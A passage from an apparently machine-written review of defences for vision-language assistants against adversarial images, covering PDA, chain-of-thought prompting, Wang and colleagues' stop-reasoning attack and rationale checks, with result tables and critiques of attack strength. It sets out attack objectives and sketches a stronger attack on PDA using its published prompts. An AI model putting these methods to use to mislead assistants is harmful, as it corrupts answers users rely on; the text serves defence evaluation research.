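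The attackers computed the altered pictures on stand-in models with default settings and didn't adapt them to ORCA. An attacker who adapted them would have to mislead several models with different image encoders, which is probably harder than changing the order of LLaVA's scores. But if all the models gave the same wrong answer at the start, ORCA would accept it without asking further questions.

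## Rewording, splitting and voting

The query decomposition of Cui and colleagues needs a list of candidate answers. *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, April 2026), short for Paraphrase-Decomposition-Aggregation, presents a newer defence that also works for open questions. It rewords the user's question, splits each version into simpler questions, puts them all to the assistant and takes a vote on the answers. The training-free defences in Fu and Zhang's survey alter the picture or its encoding. PDA changes only the text, so an operator can use it with commercial models whose weights are secret.

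### From one question to fifteen

PDA relies on a second language model, by default GPT-4.1-mini, which never sees the picture. Xu and colleagues keep the picture from it because an altered image might distort the questions it writes. For visual questions, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The language model rewords the question five times. It may swap words and short phrases for synonyms, but must keep all facts, numbers, names and negations.
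2. It splits each version into three simpler questions about single visible facts, such as whether an object is present or what colour it is.
3. The assistant answers all 15 questions about the picture.
4. For each version, the language model combines the three answers into one answer to the user's question.
5. The system returns the answer that wins a majority vote among the five versions.

The instructions for the second step use "Is this rice noodle soup?" as a worked example. They split it into four simpler questions, which ask whether thin noodle strands are visible, whether the noodles look translucent or opaque, whether there is broth, and what colour the noodles are. The answer is probably yes if strands are visible, the noodles look translucent and there is broth, and no otherwise.

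An attack that makes the assistant deny that the picture shows rice noodle soup may still leave the broth and the noodles recognisable. To make this more likely, the instructions call for descriptions instead of names, such as "long-necked animal" for a giraffe.

Splitting a question can also introduce errors. If the assistant answers each of the three decisive questions correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, the rule recognises a real rice noodle soup only 73% of the time. The language model has some freedom to correct this, because it is instructed not to rely too heavily on any one answer when combining them.

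### Why the vote brings no guarantee

Xu and colleagues took their inspiration from randomized smoothing, a defence for image classifiers. The classifier labels many copies of a picture, each with different random noise added, and the system returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that this method comes with a guarantee. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the most common label has a probability of at least p₁, and every other label has a probability of at most p₂. Then no change to the picture with a Euclidean length below

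R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is about 0.64. Even this would not cover the attacks discussed here, since changing every value in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels by 2/255 gives a length of about 3.

The proof works because the noise affects the same pixels that the attacker changes. Noisy copies of the clean picture look much like noisy copies of the altered one, so a label that is very common among the first must also be fairly common among the second.

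PDA randomly varies the text, while the attacker changes the picture. The assistant receives the same altered picture with all 15 questions, so the attacker's changes remain intact each time. If a picture misleads the assistant on every question, the vote will be unanimous and wrong, however many rewordings there are. Xu and colleagues don't claim a guarantee and leave certification to future research.

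They argue informally that attacks on pixels mostly disturb fine, low-level detail, so simpler and differently worded questions may draw on higher-level features that survive. In LLaVA, however, rewording can't change the visual tokens, but it may lead the language model to rely on the less damaged ones.

### Results on LLaVA

The main test used LLaVA-1.5 with PGD at a budget of 2/255. In Xu and colleagues' illustration, the attack is meant to change the assistant's answer to the original question. With PDA in place, the assistant never receives that question.

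They compared PDA with two kinds of defence. SmoothLLM and SemanticSmooth, which were designed for attacks on text, alter the prompt several times and take a vote over the answers. This test used ten altered prompts per question. TeCoA and FARE retrain the CLIP encoder on altered images. TeCoA trains it to classify those images correctly. FARE, introduced in *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024), trains it to encode an altered image the same way the original CLIP encodes the clean version. The table gives accuracy in percent for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA.

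| Defence | VQA V2, clean | VQA V2, attacked | ImageNet-D, clean | ImageNet-D, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 44.5 | 62.5 | 24.8 |
| SmoothLLM, swapped characters | 86.6 | 45.3 | 61.0 | 26.0 |
| SemanticSmooth, paraphrases | 85.0 | 45.2 | 63.8 | 27.6 |
| TeCoA | 78.7 | 68.9 | 61.3 | 56.9 |
| FARE | 82.8 | 70.3 | 64.0 | 51.1 |
| PDA | 87.1 | 75.4 | 75.8 | 57.0 |

PDA had the highest accuracy in every column and needed no training. With the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, it raised accuracy under attack from 59.3% to 78.7% on VQA V2 and from 32.0% to 56.6% on ImageNet-D, but TeCoA and FARE did better on ImageNet-D, with 61.1% and 62.5%.

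To build its test set, *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used an image generator to draw objects with odd backgrounds, textures and materials, such as a backpack in a wheat field. It kept only the pictures that four vision models, including three versions of CLIP, all misclassified. Its prompt to assistants offered two options, the true class and the wrong class that CLIP ranked highest. The published examples for PDA use the same two-option form. In one, the attacked assistant chooses "jeans" over "t shirt" and PDA reverses the choice.

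Random guessing between two options gives 50% accuracy. LLaVA scored 24.8% under attack, so guessing would have gained about 25 of the 32 points that PDA gained. PDA was 25.8 points above chance on clean pictures and 7.0 points above it on altered ones, so the attack removed 73% of its margin over chance.

PDA raised accuracy on clean ImageNet-D pictures from 62.5% to 75.8%, which also suggests that much of its benefit there is unrelated to the attack. It removed 35% of the mistakes on clean pictures and 43% of those on altered ones, compared with 7% and 56% on VQA V2. In contrast, the added descriptions and query decomposition of Cui and colleagues removed at least as many mistakes without an attack as with one in most of their tests. The VQA V2 result is consistent with a real defence, but also with an attack fitted too closely to the original question.

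PDA helped captions less. Their CLIPScore, which measures similarity to the reference descriptions, fell from 0.858 on clean pictures to 0.753 under attack. PDA raised it to 0.774, compared with 0.806 for FARE. To correct a caption of an altered picture, PDA extracts the caption's claims, asks the assistant questions to check them, and edits only what the answers clearly contradict. A mistake stays in the caption if the assistant repeats it in those answers.

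### What voting can contribute

Suppose five votes are independent and each is right with probability p. The probability that at least three are right is

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

Majority voting would lower accuracy here because it strengthens whichever outcome is already more likely, right or wrong. Undefended accuracy would fall from 0.445 to 0.398 on VQA V2 and from 0.248 to 0.101 on ImageNet-D.

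Real pictures differ in difficulty, and voting helps with those on which the assistant is right more than half the time. But the chance of a correct majority (P) is never more than about 1.2 times the chance that a single answer is correct (p). If p still averages 0.445 and the votes on each picture are independent, even the most favourable mix of pictures gives a correct majority only 53% of the time, compared with the 75.4% that PDA reached.

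The exception is a question with many possible answers, where wrong votes can split. If no two wrong votes ever agreed, two right votes out of five would be enough to win, and the same p of 0.445 would give a success rate of 74%. Wrong votes can't split when there are two options or on most yes-or-no questions, and they wouldn't split on other questions if an attack kept pushing the assistant towards the same wrong answer.

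Voting on its own also brought little benefit in these measurements. SemanticSmooth voted over ten rewordings and scored 45.2% on VQA V2, less than a percentage point above the undefended model. Self-consistency, which samples several answers to a question and takes the most common one, reached 49%.

A majority of five independent votes would reach 75.4% only if each version of the question yielded the right answer about 64% of the time. Three simpler questions together must therefore lead to the right answer much more often than the original question did. The simpler questions may be easier, the attack may affect them less, or the second language model may be good at discarding implausible answers. That model may also guess well from the wording of the question, but Xu and colleagues didn't use a blank image to check this.

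### Cheaper variants and weaker helpers

Xu and colleagues also tested three shorter versions of PDA, none of which splits the question:

- PDA-PV rewords the question five times, has the assistant answer each version and takes a vote.
- PDA-RDA has the assistant add a brief reason to each answer, then lets the language model read all five and decide.
- PDA-RJV collects the same answers and reasons, but the language model judges each one separately before the vote.

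The next table gives their accuracy in percent on altered pictures with the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA. The times are for the larger LLaVA on one graphics card.

| Version | Seconds per picture | VQA V2 | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.5 | 47.2 | 26.8 |
| PDA-PV | 5.5 | 58.4 | 57.0 |
| PDA-RDA | 6.0 | 61.2 | 45.8 |
| PDA-RJV | 10.5 | 65.2 | 49.0 |
| Full PDA, from the main test | 15.5 | 75.4 | 57.0 |

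The undefended scores are two to three points higher than in the main test, and Xu and colleagues don't explain why. Even so, more than half of the gain on VQA V2 seems possible without splitting the question, and splitting may account for the remaining ten points or so.

On ImageNet-D, PDA-PV matched the full procedure in about a third of the time. It rewords the question freely, so the correct choice stays the same but the meaning can change. For example, "jeans or t shirt" becomes "lower body wear or upper body wear", or "leg area or chest area". SemanticSmooth also reworded the question and took a vote, but it stayed closer to the original meaning and scored only 27.6%.

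An attack that makes the assistant write "jeans" may fail when "jeans" is no longer one of the options. Similarly, the attacks that Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested lost most of their effect when the prompt changed.

More rewordings didn't consistently help. On ImageNet-D, PDA-RJV scored 49.2% with three, 53.2% with five and 52.2% with nine. This pattern could arise either because the votes mostly agree or because they are independent and right about half the time. The figures also seem noisy. On the same test, an assistant called InternVL3 scored 39.2% with five rewordings, 29.2% with seven and 39.0% with nine.

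The choice of the second language model, the helper, can greatly affect accuracy. Ovis2, another open assistant, scored 88.0% on altered VQA V2 pictures without any defence. It scored 90.0% with DeepSeek-Chat as the helper but 61.2% with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, so a poor helper can apparently reduce accuracy more than the attack does.

### Transferred images and commercial models

Xu and colleagues tested commercial models by altering pictures with an attack on LLaVA and submitting them to GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. They don't state which versions of Claude and Gemini they used. The table gives accuracy in percent without and with PDA.

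| Model | ImageNet-D | VQA V2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67 / 76 | 81 / 90 |
| Claude | 61 / 70 | 82 / 88 |
| Gemini | 67 / 72 | 76 / 86 |

The scores on clean pictures are missing, so it is unclear whether the altered pictures harmed these models. On ImageNet-D, PDA gained 5 to 9 points, less than the 13 it gained with LLaVA on clean pictures.

The gains of 6 to 10 points on VQA V2 are harder to explain in this way, because PDA gained only one point there with LLaVA on clean pictures. Formatting may explain some of the difference. VQA V2 gives credit for short answers that match what people wrote, and PDA's language model is told to return only a number, a "yes" or "no", or a few words. A commercial model that tends to write longer answers could score higher with PDA for this reason, even without an attack.

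Xu and colleagues also tested three attacks that don't need the victim's weights, including those of Cui and colleagues and of Zhao and colleagues. These barely worked on ImageNet-D, where the model still scored between 56% and 61% undefended, and higher with PDA, between 61% and 64%. If the victim was the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA from the main test, its score fell 12 to 15 points from its score on clean pictures with PDA and at most 7 points without it, so PDA's advantage was smaller than on clean pictures.

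### An attack that averages over rewordings

Attacks that ignore the defence are common in this field. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes the standard setting for test-time defences as attacking CLIP without any defence, then applying the defence to the resulting images. In *T-VSS*, Jang, Seo and colleagues (2026) also hide their defence from the attacker in their main tests. The defence combines 64 views of each picture and keeps 45.8% accuracy on average with one version of CLIP.

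*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examined defences for image classifiers that run an optimisation on each new input. Under careful attacks, none was significantly better than an ordinary robust model, and some weakened the model they were supposed to protect. PDA does no such optimisation, but it also uses extra computation on each input to try to undo an attack, so there is good reason to ask for more evidence that it works.

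Xu and colleagues did test an attacker who knows about PDA. They used EOT, averaging the loss over PDA's random choices:

maximise E[L(f_PDA(x + δ; p, d), y)] over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here p stands for the rewordings and d for the ways of splitting them. One attack averaged over p, another over d, and a third over both. The table gives accuracy in percent at a budget of 2/255.

| Attack | No defence, ImageNet-D | No defence, VQA V2 | PDA, ImageNet-D | PDA, VQA V2 |
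|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 25 | 45 | 57 | 75 |
| EOT over rewordings | 20 | 41 | 53 | 72 |
| EOT over splits | 23 | 40 | 55 | 70 |
| EOT over both | 21 | 42 | 54 | 74 |

PDA's accuracy fell as low as 53% on ImageNet-D and 70% on VQA V2. Xu and colleagues conclude that its gains don't come merely from an attack that didn't account for the random rewordings. That conclusion would follow if the attack used in this test were strong. The test does go beyond usual practice in the field.

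The PDA paper doesn't report the number of PGD steps, the number of rewordings and splits sampled at each step, the number of pictures tested, or how the gradient was computed. PDA's final answer depends on text that the assistant writes and on how a second language model interprets that text. The default helper, GPT-4.1-mini, runs on OpenAI's servers and gives outsiders no gradients. The attack must therefore have used some substitute for the real objective, and the attack's strength depends on which substitute it used.

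### Signs of a weak attack

The published numbers allow all three of the checks for a weak attack described earlier, and each of them raises doubts.

The attack over both rewordings and splits was sometimes weaker than an attack over only one of them, although knowing more should never make an attack less effective. On VQA V2, PDA scored 74% against the joint attack but 70% against the attack that averaged over splits alone. On ImageNet-D, the joint attack was weaker than the one over rewordings. These gaps are small enough to be chance, especially as the number of pictures is unknown.

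All three EOT attacks damaged the undefended model more than plain PGD did, although they were optimised against PDA and plain PGD targeted the undefended model directly. On ImageNet-D, the undefended model's accuracy was 25% under plain PGD and 20% under EOT over rewordings. Plain PGD had the same budget and could have produced the same images, so it evidently fell well short of the best attack.

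Accuracy should also fall towards zero as the budget grows. The next table shows the results of plain PGD in percent.

| Budget | No defence, ImageNet-D | No defence, VQA V2 | PDA, ImageNet-D | PDA, VQA V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 25 | 45 | 57 | 75 |
| 4/255 | 22 | 42 | 56 | 74 |
| 6/255 | 19 | 40 | 53 | 74 |
| 8/255 | 17 | 39 | 54 | 72 |

Xu and colleagues take the nearly flat results for PDA as evidence that it withstands larger changes. But on VQA V2, quadrupling the attack budget also lowered the undefended model's accuracy by only six points, and that model still kept 39% of its accuracy at a budget of 8/255.

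JPEG compression, a defence known to fail, also looked stronger than it should. Compressing each picture before the assistant saw it gave 51% on ImageNet-D and 68% on VQA V2, not far below PDA's 57% and 75%. Athalye and colleagues had already defeated this defence for image classifiers in 2018 by ignoring the compression when they computed the gradient. Applying random changes to the picture did better than JPEG, with 55% and 70%.

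Combining PDA with random changes to the image brought accuracy to 67% and 80%. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that image and text defences complement each other. The same result would also be expected if the adversarial images were fragile, so that each further disturbance stopped a few more of them from fooling the model.

Prompting LLaVA to reason step by step gave 53% on ImageNet-D but only 51% on VQA V2. PDA's advantage over this approach is therefore mainly on VQA V2.

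### A stronger attack on the same assistant

Schlarmann and colleagues had attacked the same 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 two years earlier. They reduced its accuracy on VQA V2 to 2.9% at a budget of 2/255 and to 0.0% at 4/255. The undefended model in the PDA tests kept 45% and 42%.

Their attack tried several approaches on each of 500 pictures and stopped only when the answer scored zero. It began with 100 rounds of APGD against each of the five most common correct answers. If the assistant still got any credit, the attack switched to more precise arithmetic, then tried to force the answers "Maybe" and "Word". These answers are wrong for almost every question, so forcing them removes the benefit of lucky guesses.

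Their LLaVA scored 74.5% on clean pictures, compared with 86.2% in the tests of PDA, so the two groups must have used different questions or scoring rules. Those differences might explain a gap of ten or fifteen points under attack, but they are unlikely to explain one of more than forty.

The retrained encoders TeCoA and FARE provide some protection, but a stronger attack lowers their scores considerably. At 2/255, they kept 68.9% and 70.3% on VQA V2 in the tests of PDA. Schlarmann and colleagues tested two versions of each with a stronger attack, and all four kept between 33.8% and 41.0%. How far PDA's 75.4% would fall under that attack is unknown, but its five-point lead over FARE is weak evidence of which is more robust.

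Nobody appears to have published a replication of PDA or a new attack on it since April 2026. Most of what such an attack needs is available, because Xu and colleagues printed their instructions to the language model in full. An attacker could use these to generate many sets of simpler questions, then decide which answers would lead to a false conclusion. With sᵢⱼ for the j-th question in the i-th set and aᵢⱼ for the answer the attacker wants, the attack would be

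minimise the sum of L(f(x + δ, sᵢⱼ), aᵢⱼ) over all i and j, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

This is the summed loss of the cross-prompt attacks, with a separate target for each question. It avoids the problem of the missing gradient because it needs only the assistant's own answers. The attacker would then test the picture on newly generated questions and run the full PDA to see whether the vote changes.

PDA's best protection against this would be that it is hard to make one picture support many consistent false answers. Some questions are easier to attack, though. Under the rule for rice noodle soup, the attacker only needs a picture that reliably makes the assistant deny there is any broth. For a choice between jeans and a t-shirt, the attacker would have to make the assistant report the wrong garment, the wrong part of the body and the wrong material, whichever of these the language model asks about.

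## Asking the model to reason before it answers

PDA asks for simpler facts about the picture one at a time. An operator can also tell the assistant to write down such facts before it answers, all in one reply. This is called chain-of-thought prompting, and the text before the answer is called the rationale. The tests of PDA included chain-of-thought prompting only as a baseline.

In *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) tested whether reasoning before answering helps a model withstand an attacker who has its weights and knows the exact prompt. Reasoning protected many answers from a standard attack, but much of that benefit disappeared when they designed an attack that makes the model skip its reasoning.

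### The models and the questions

The researchers tested MiniGPT-4 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, OpenFlamingo with 9 billion and LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion. LLaVA could not reason on request, so they first fine-tuned it to do that. The multiple-choice questions came from ScienceQA and from A-OKVQA, which asks about everyday scenes and requires common sense. They prompted each model to write a rationale of at least three sentences and then infer the answer from it.

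The attack was PGD with up to 200 rounds and a budget of 16/255. It used only questions that each model had answered correctly with reasoning, so accuracy with reasoning was 100% before the attack. Without reasoning, the same models got between 35% and 92% of these questions right, so this choice of questions favours reasoning.

### Three objectives for the attacker

Write o for the model's output on the clean image and o′ for its output on the altered one. Let a(o) be the letter of the chosen option and r(o) the rationale. Within the budget, the attacker maximises one of the following:

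- Answer attack: CE(a(o′), a(o))
- Rationale attack: KL(r(o′), r(o)) + CE(a(o′), a(o))
- Stop-reasoning attack: −CE(o′, T) + CE(a(o′), a(o))

CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the original letter a low probability. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which grows as the word probabilities in the rationale move away from those for the clean image.

T is a fixed template, "The answer is.", followed by an end-of-text marker. Because of the minus sign, the attacker gains by making the output resemble the template. If the model's first words are "The answer is", it has started answering before writing any rationale, and the other term pushes it towards a wrong letter.

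The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | No reasoning, clean | No reasoning, answer attack | Reasoning, answer attack | Reasoning, rationale attack | Reasoning, stop-reasoning attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4-7B, A-OKVQA | 61.38 | 0.76 | 16.06 | 29.06 | 2.87 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B, A-OKVQA | 42.65 | 1.45 | 17.97 | 36.84 | 10.53 |
| OpenFlamingo, A-OKVQA | 34.80 | 3.52 | 11.14 | 10.79 | 4.95 |
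| LLaVA, A-OKVQA | 92.21 | 0.74 | 36.22 | 21.88 | 12.02 |
| MiniGPT-4-7B, ScienceQA | 66.28 | 1.17 | 31.51 | 44.40 | 11.20 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B, ScienceQA | 63.64 | 13.75 | 33.78 | 45.69 | 30.89 |
| OpenFlamingo, ScienceQA | 34.55 | 3.66 | 34.73 | 28.87 | 20.04 |
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 83.17 | 1.13 | 56.96 | 49.27 | 22.39 |

Reasoning before answering helped LLaVA on ScienceQA the most. Under the answer attack, its accuracy was 1.13% without reasoning and 56.96% with it. Attacking the rationale as well reduced this to 49.27%, and the stop-reasoning attack reduced it to 22.39%. When models reasoned first, the stop-reasoning attack lowered accuracy more than the other two attacks for every pair of model and dataset.

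The selection of questions matters most for OpenFlamingo. On A-OKVQA, about a tenth of the answers it got right without reasoning stayed correct under the answer attack (3.52% out of 34.80%). With reasoning, the share was 11.14%, hardly more. For LLaVA, correcting for the selection of questions changes almost nothing.

### Why reasoning helped

Each word a language model writes depends on the image, the prompt and everything it has written so far. Once it has written that the picture shows a panda, it is likely to answer "panda", even if the altered picture alone would favour "monkey".

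Let q be the share of altered pictures for which the model still writes a rationale that supports the correct answer. Let u be the chance of a correct answer after such a rationale, and v the chance after a misleading one. Then

accuracy = q·u + (1 − q)·v

Suppose, with made-up values, that the model writes a correct rationale with probability q = 0.6, and then answers correctly with probability u = 0.9 if the rationale is correct and v = 0.05 if it is wrong. Its accuracy is 56%. An attacker can lower q by corrupting the rationale, or lower u by making the model contradict a correct one. The stop-reasoning attack needs to do neither, because it makes the model skip the rationale and choose its answer directly from the altered image and the question.

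Wang and colleagues found that when an attack on the answer succeeded, the rationale also changed in 100% of cases for MiniGPT-4, 84% for OpenFlamingo and 98% for LLaVA, although the attack's objective doesn't include the rationale. The paper doesn't report how often the rationale changed when the attack failed, or under random noise of the same size. Those rates could be nearly as high, because almost any disturbance of the image may change a few words in a paragraph of free text.

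The researchers also looked more closely at 100 A-OKVQA examples per model under the rationale attack, separating changes to words that were crucial for the answer from trivial ones. Successful attacks usually involved a crucial change. When the rationale changed little or not at all, the model tended to keep its correct answer. This also explains why the rationale attack often did worse than the answer attack. The KL term rewards any change of wording, so the attacker can use up the budget on words that don't matter.

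The crucial word in the rationale was sometimes the answer itself. In that case, the two would be expected to change together, and the altered picture could be causing both changes independently. A better test would keep the altered picture, insert the rationale from the clean one and see whether the correct answer returns. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) describes a related manipulation, in which the model has to continue from a misleading start to its reasoning, but it alters the text, not the picture.

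### Facts from the picture and facts from the text

Reasoning in text before answering doesn't repair visual tokens that an attack has corrupted. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) makes this point about text reasoning in general, and *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) suggests it may be why commercial models trained to reason were no more robust than their ordinary counterparts. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* finds that an attack does most of its harm in the visual features, before they reach the language model.

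When an adversarial image misleads the model, its rationale can repeat the mistake. In one example, a model looking at an altered photograph of a panda described a "black and white photograph of a bison", keeping the panda's colours but naming the wrong animal.

Reasoning should help more when the model can get its facts from somewhere other than the image. Consistent with this, all four models kept more accuracy with reasoning on ScienceQA than on A-OKVQA under every attack. Many ScienceQA questions can be answered from their text, so a model that writes out the relevant science has already committed to the correct answer before it gives the option letter.

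Text alone didn't protect the models when they answered directly, though. LLaVA's accuracy on ScienceQA fell to 1.13% without reasoning, even though it probably knew many of the answers without the picture. It kept most of its ScienceQA accuracy in the experiments of Cui and colleagues, whose attack targeted only the encoder. This attack targeted the answer letter, so a question that doesn't need the picture is safe only if the attack doesn't push for a wrong answer to it.

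Wang and colleagues also ran a test where the text gives no help. They asked "What is the class of the image?" about ImageNet photographs, with 4, 8 or 16 options. Under the answer attack, accuracy without reasoning was 0% in all three versions. With reasoning, it was 4.19%, 1.06% and 3.32% respectively. They conclude that reasoning adds almost nothing on simple tasks. It is just as likely that reasoning fails here mainly because every fact in the rationale has to come from the altered picture.

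ScienceQA could distinguish between these explanations, because *MMICL* had already sorted the dataset's picture questions by whether a person needs the picture to answer them. If reasoning protects the model by drawing on the text, most of the 56 points LLaVA gained should come from questions that can be answered without the picture.

### How much of the gain the attack removed

The paper concludes that the stop-reasoning attack eliminates the extra robustness. The next table can be used to check this claim. The gain is the difference that reasoning made under the answer attack, and the last column shows how much of that gain the stop-reasoning attack removed.

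| | Gain from reasoning, points | Removed, points | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4-7B, A-OKVQA | 15.3 | 13.2 | 86% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B, A-OKVQA | 16.5 | 7.4 | 45% |
| OpenFlamingo, A-OKVQA | 7.6 | 6.2 | 81% |
| LLaVA, A-OKVQA | 35.5 | 24.2 | 68% |
| MiniGPT-4-7B, ScienceQA | 30.3 | 20.3 | 67% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B, ScienceQA | 20.0 | 2.9 | 14% |
| OpenFlamingo, ScienceQA | 31.1 | 14.7 | 47% |
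| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 55.8 | 34.6 | 62% |

The attack nearly eliminated the benefit of reasoning for MiniGPT-4-7B on A-OKVQA, where accuracy under attack was 2.87% with reasoning and 0.76% without. It did not eliminate the benefit for LLaVA on ScienceQA, where accuracy under attack was still 21 points higher with reasoning than without. The attack made little difference to MiniGPT-4-13B on ScienceQA.

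The researchers give two possible reasons for the remaining gap. The prompts with and without reasoning differ, and the attack didn't always stop the reasoning. MiniGPT-4 still wrote a rationale for 5.35% of the A-OKVQA pictures, which could account for the whole gap. If the model did as badly on the other pictures as it did without reasoning, it would need only 40% accuracy on these to reach 2.87% overall.

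The paper doesn't report how often LLaVA skipped the rationale. If LLaVA scored 1.13% on the ScienceQA pictures where it did so and 56.96% on the others, it would have had to keep reasoning on 38% of all the pictures.

Some of the wrong answers were less harmful than others. In two of the published examples, the model stopped under the stop-reasoning attack before choosing any letter. That counts as a success for the attacker, but a user would notice the missing answer.

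Making a model give a particular wrong answer is harder than making it give any wrong answer. In a separate test on MiniGPT-4, the researchers picked a wrong option at random for each question and tried to make the model choose it. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

| | A-OKVQA | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, answer attack | 86.92 | 85.27 |
| Reasoning, answer attack | 61.19 | 49.87 |
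| Reasoning, rationale attack | 52.23 | 38.22 |
| Reasoning, stop-reasoning attack | 62.84 | 64.91 |

More of the protection remained against targeted attacks. On A-OKVQA, stopping the reasoning helped the attacker by less than two points, and reasoning still prevented about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

### Robustness or a weak attack

The accuracy that remained may be due more to how the attack was run than to reasoning. Having the model write a full reply in each of 200 rounds would take too long, so Wang and colleagues had it write a new one only every ten rounds. In the other rounds, they fed it a reply it had written earlier and read off the probability of each next word in a single pass.

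Between refreshes, the attacker is therefore changing the probability of a letter that follows an old rationale. As the picture changes, the model may stop writing that rationale, and the gradient is then computed from text the model would no longer produce. In the published algorithm, the refreshed reply also seems to become the new reference. The rationale attack would then push the model away from its latest rationale, even if that rationale was already wrong.

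The stopping rule makes this worse. The attack ends as soon as the single pass gives a wrong letter. The model then writes its real reply, and if that is correct, the researchers count the picture as a failure and don't resume the attack. A direct answer has almost no earlier text that could go stale, so this flaw mainly protects models that reason.

The results show some of the signs of a weak attack described earlier. With reasoning, MiniGPT-4-7B had 25.55% accuracy on ScienceQA under the answer attack with a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy should have been no higher with a budget of 16/255, but it was 31.51%.

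Without any reasoning, MiniGPT-4-13B also kept 13.75% on ScienceQA, while no other model kept more than 4% on either set of questions. The attack was evidently less effective against this model already, so the model's 30.89% under the stop-reasoning attack is poor evidence that reasoning is hard to defeat.

A stronger attack would use a complete target text, as the targeted cross-prompt attacks do. For the stop-reasoning attack, this would be "The answer is (A)." with a wrong letter filled in. Because this text never changes, the single pass gives its exact probability at every step of the attack. The attacker could try every wrong letter, repeat the attack from several random starts and continue until the model's own written reply is wrong. Even without new attacks, scoring each picture by the most harmful of the existing three would lower the measured accuracy if the answer or rationale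 attack succeeded on any picture that the stop-reasoning attack missed.

### Refusing answers without a rationale

The operator could easily recognise and reject a reply that consists only of "The answer is (A)." The researchers dismiss this check in one sentence. They write that a simple image doesn't require reasoning, so the check would reject too many good answers.

They give no false-alarm rate, but even a low one would be a nuisance if altered pictures are rare. Suppose one picture in a thousand is altered, and the model skips the rationale for 95% of altered pictures and 5% of clean ones. Only about one in fifty of the replies rejected for lacking a rationale would then come from an altered picture.

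The objection is weaker if the operator asks the model again instead of refusing to answer. The software could also stop the model from writing "The answer is" before it has produced three sentences, or split the task into two calls, one for the rationale and one for the answer. An unnecessary rationale for a clean picture only adds a little time. Refusing only replaces a wrong answer with no answer, which is useful mainly when a person can take over.

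If the model always had to write a rationale, the attacker would have to use one of the other two attacks. The more effective one left LLaVA with 49.27% accuracy on ScienceQA and 21.88% on A-OKVQA, and MiniGPT-4-7B with 16.06% on A-OKVQA. These figures are upper limits on what the rule could achieve, because the attacks weren't designed for it. An attacker who knew the rule could choose a target text with three sentences of harmless filler followed by the wrong letter. Longer target texts are harder to force because the attacker has to control more words, but how much harder is unknown in this case.

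### Checking what the rationale says

The operator could check the rationale for filler and false statements. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) tries this on DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes a plan before it moves a robot arm. The check compares the plan with the user's instruction, mainly to see whether both name the same object.

The researchers measured detection with a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The check scored 0.996 when they replaced the object in the plan with another, but 0.493 when they also put the correct name back somewhere in the plan. Altered images got past the check without any such edits to the plan. Against the one-step attack FGSM, the score never exceeded 0.692 at any of the five perturbation budgets. The researchers explain that an altered image affects the plan and the movement together, so comparing the two reveals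 little.

The same study compares DeepThinkVLA with OpenVLA-OFT, which doesn't reason. Under ten rounds of PGD at 8/255, DeepThinkVLA completed 49.8% of its simulated tasks and OpenVLA-OFT completed 18.2%. Reasoning may explain some of this gap, but the models also differ in size, in their image encoders and in how they produce movements. Under FGSM, OpenVLA-OFT did better, completing 83.5% of its tasks compared with 55.8% for DeepThinkVLA.

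A fairer test compares DeepThinkVLA with and without its reasoning. Under heavy random noise, its success rate was only 1.5 percentage points higher with reasoning, a difference that could easily be chance. Trinh and colleagues report this comparison for noise but not for PGD, where an effect would matter most.

They also tested the rationale's causal effect by changing it directly, which the work on multiple-choice questions does not do. Replacing the object in the plan lowered the success rate by only about 8 points, so the robot evidently followed its written plan loosely. If an assistant's answers depend on its rationale as loosely, an attacker may not need to change the rationale much.

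### Reasoning with a close-up

Some systems give the model a second view of part of the image while it reasons. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one behind PDA) studies a method in which the model first marks the region most relevant to the question. The system then crops that region and gives the model the close-up along with the full picture. Because this intermediate step is a piece of the image, it can contain the attacker's changes.

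The researchers tested two models on four sets of questions with eight kinds of ordinary image damage and four attacks, including PGD. The models lost an average of 26.3% of their accuracy with the close-up and 18.6% without it, but they were still more accurate with the close-up in 79 of the 96 comparisons. Under PGD, accuracy was higher with the close-up in seven of eight comparisons and the same in the eighth.

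The attacks were too weak to show how much the close-up helps or hurts. On bird photographs, LLaVA without the close-up scored 58% on clean pictures but 64% to 66% under three of the four attacks, so these attacks apparently improved its answers. The paper's table of losses lists these increases as drops.

The researchers attribute most of the extra damage to bad crops. To make the model less dependent on its own choice of region, they added a separate object detector that supplies it with more regions. Their attacks used the same strategy with and without the close-up and didn't target the choice of region. An attacker who targeted that choice could try to make the model crop an irrelevant part of the image, much as the stop-reasoning attack targets the reasoning that was supposed to help.

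## Models trained to reason at length

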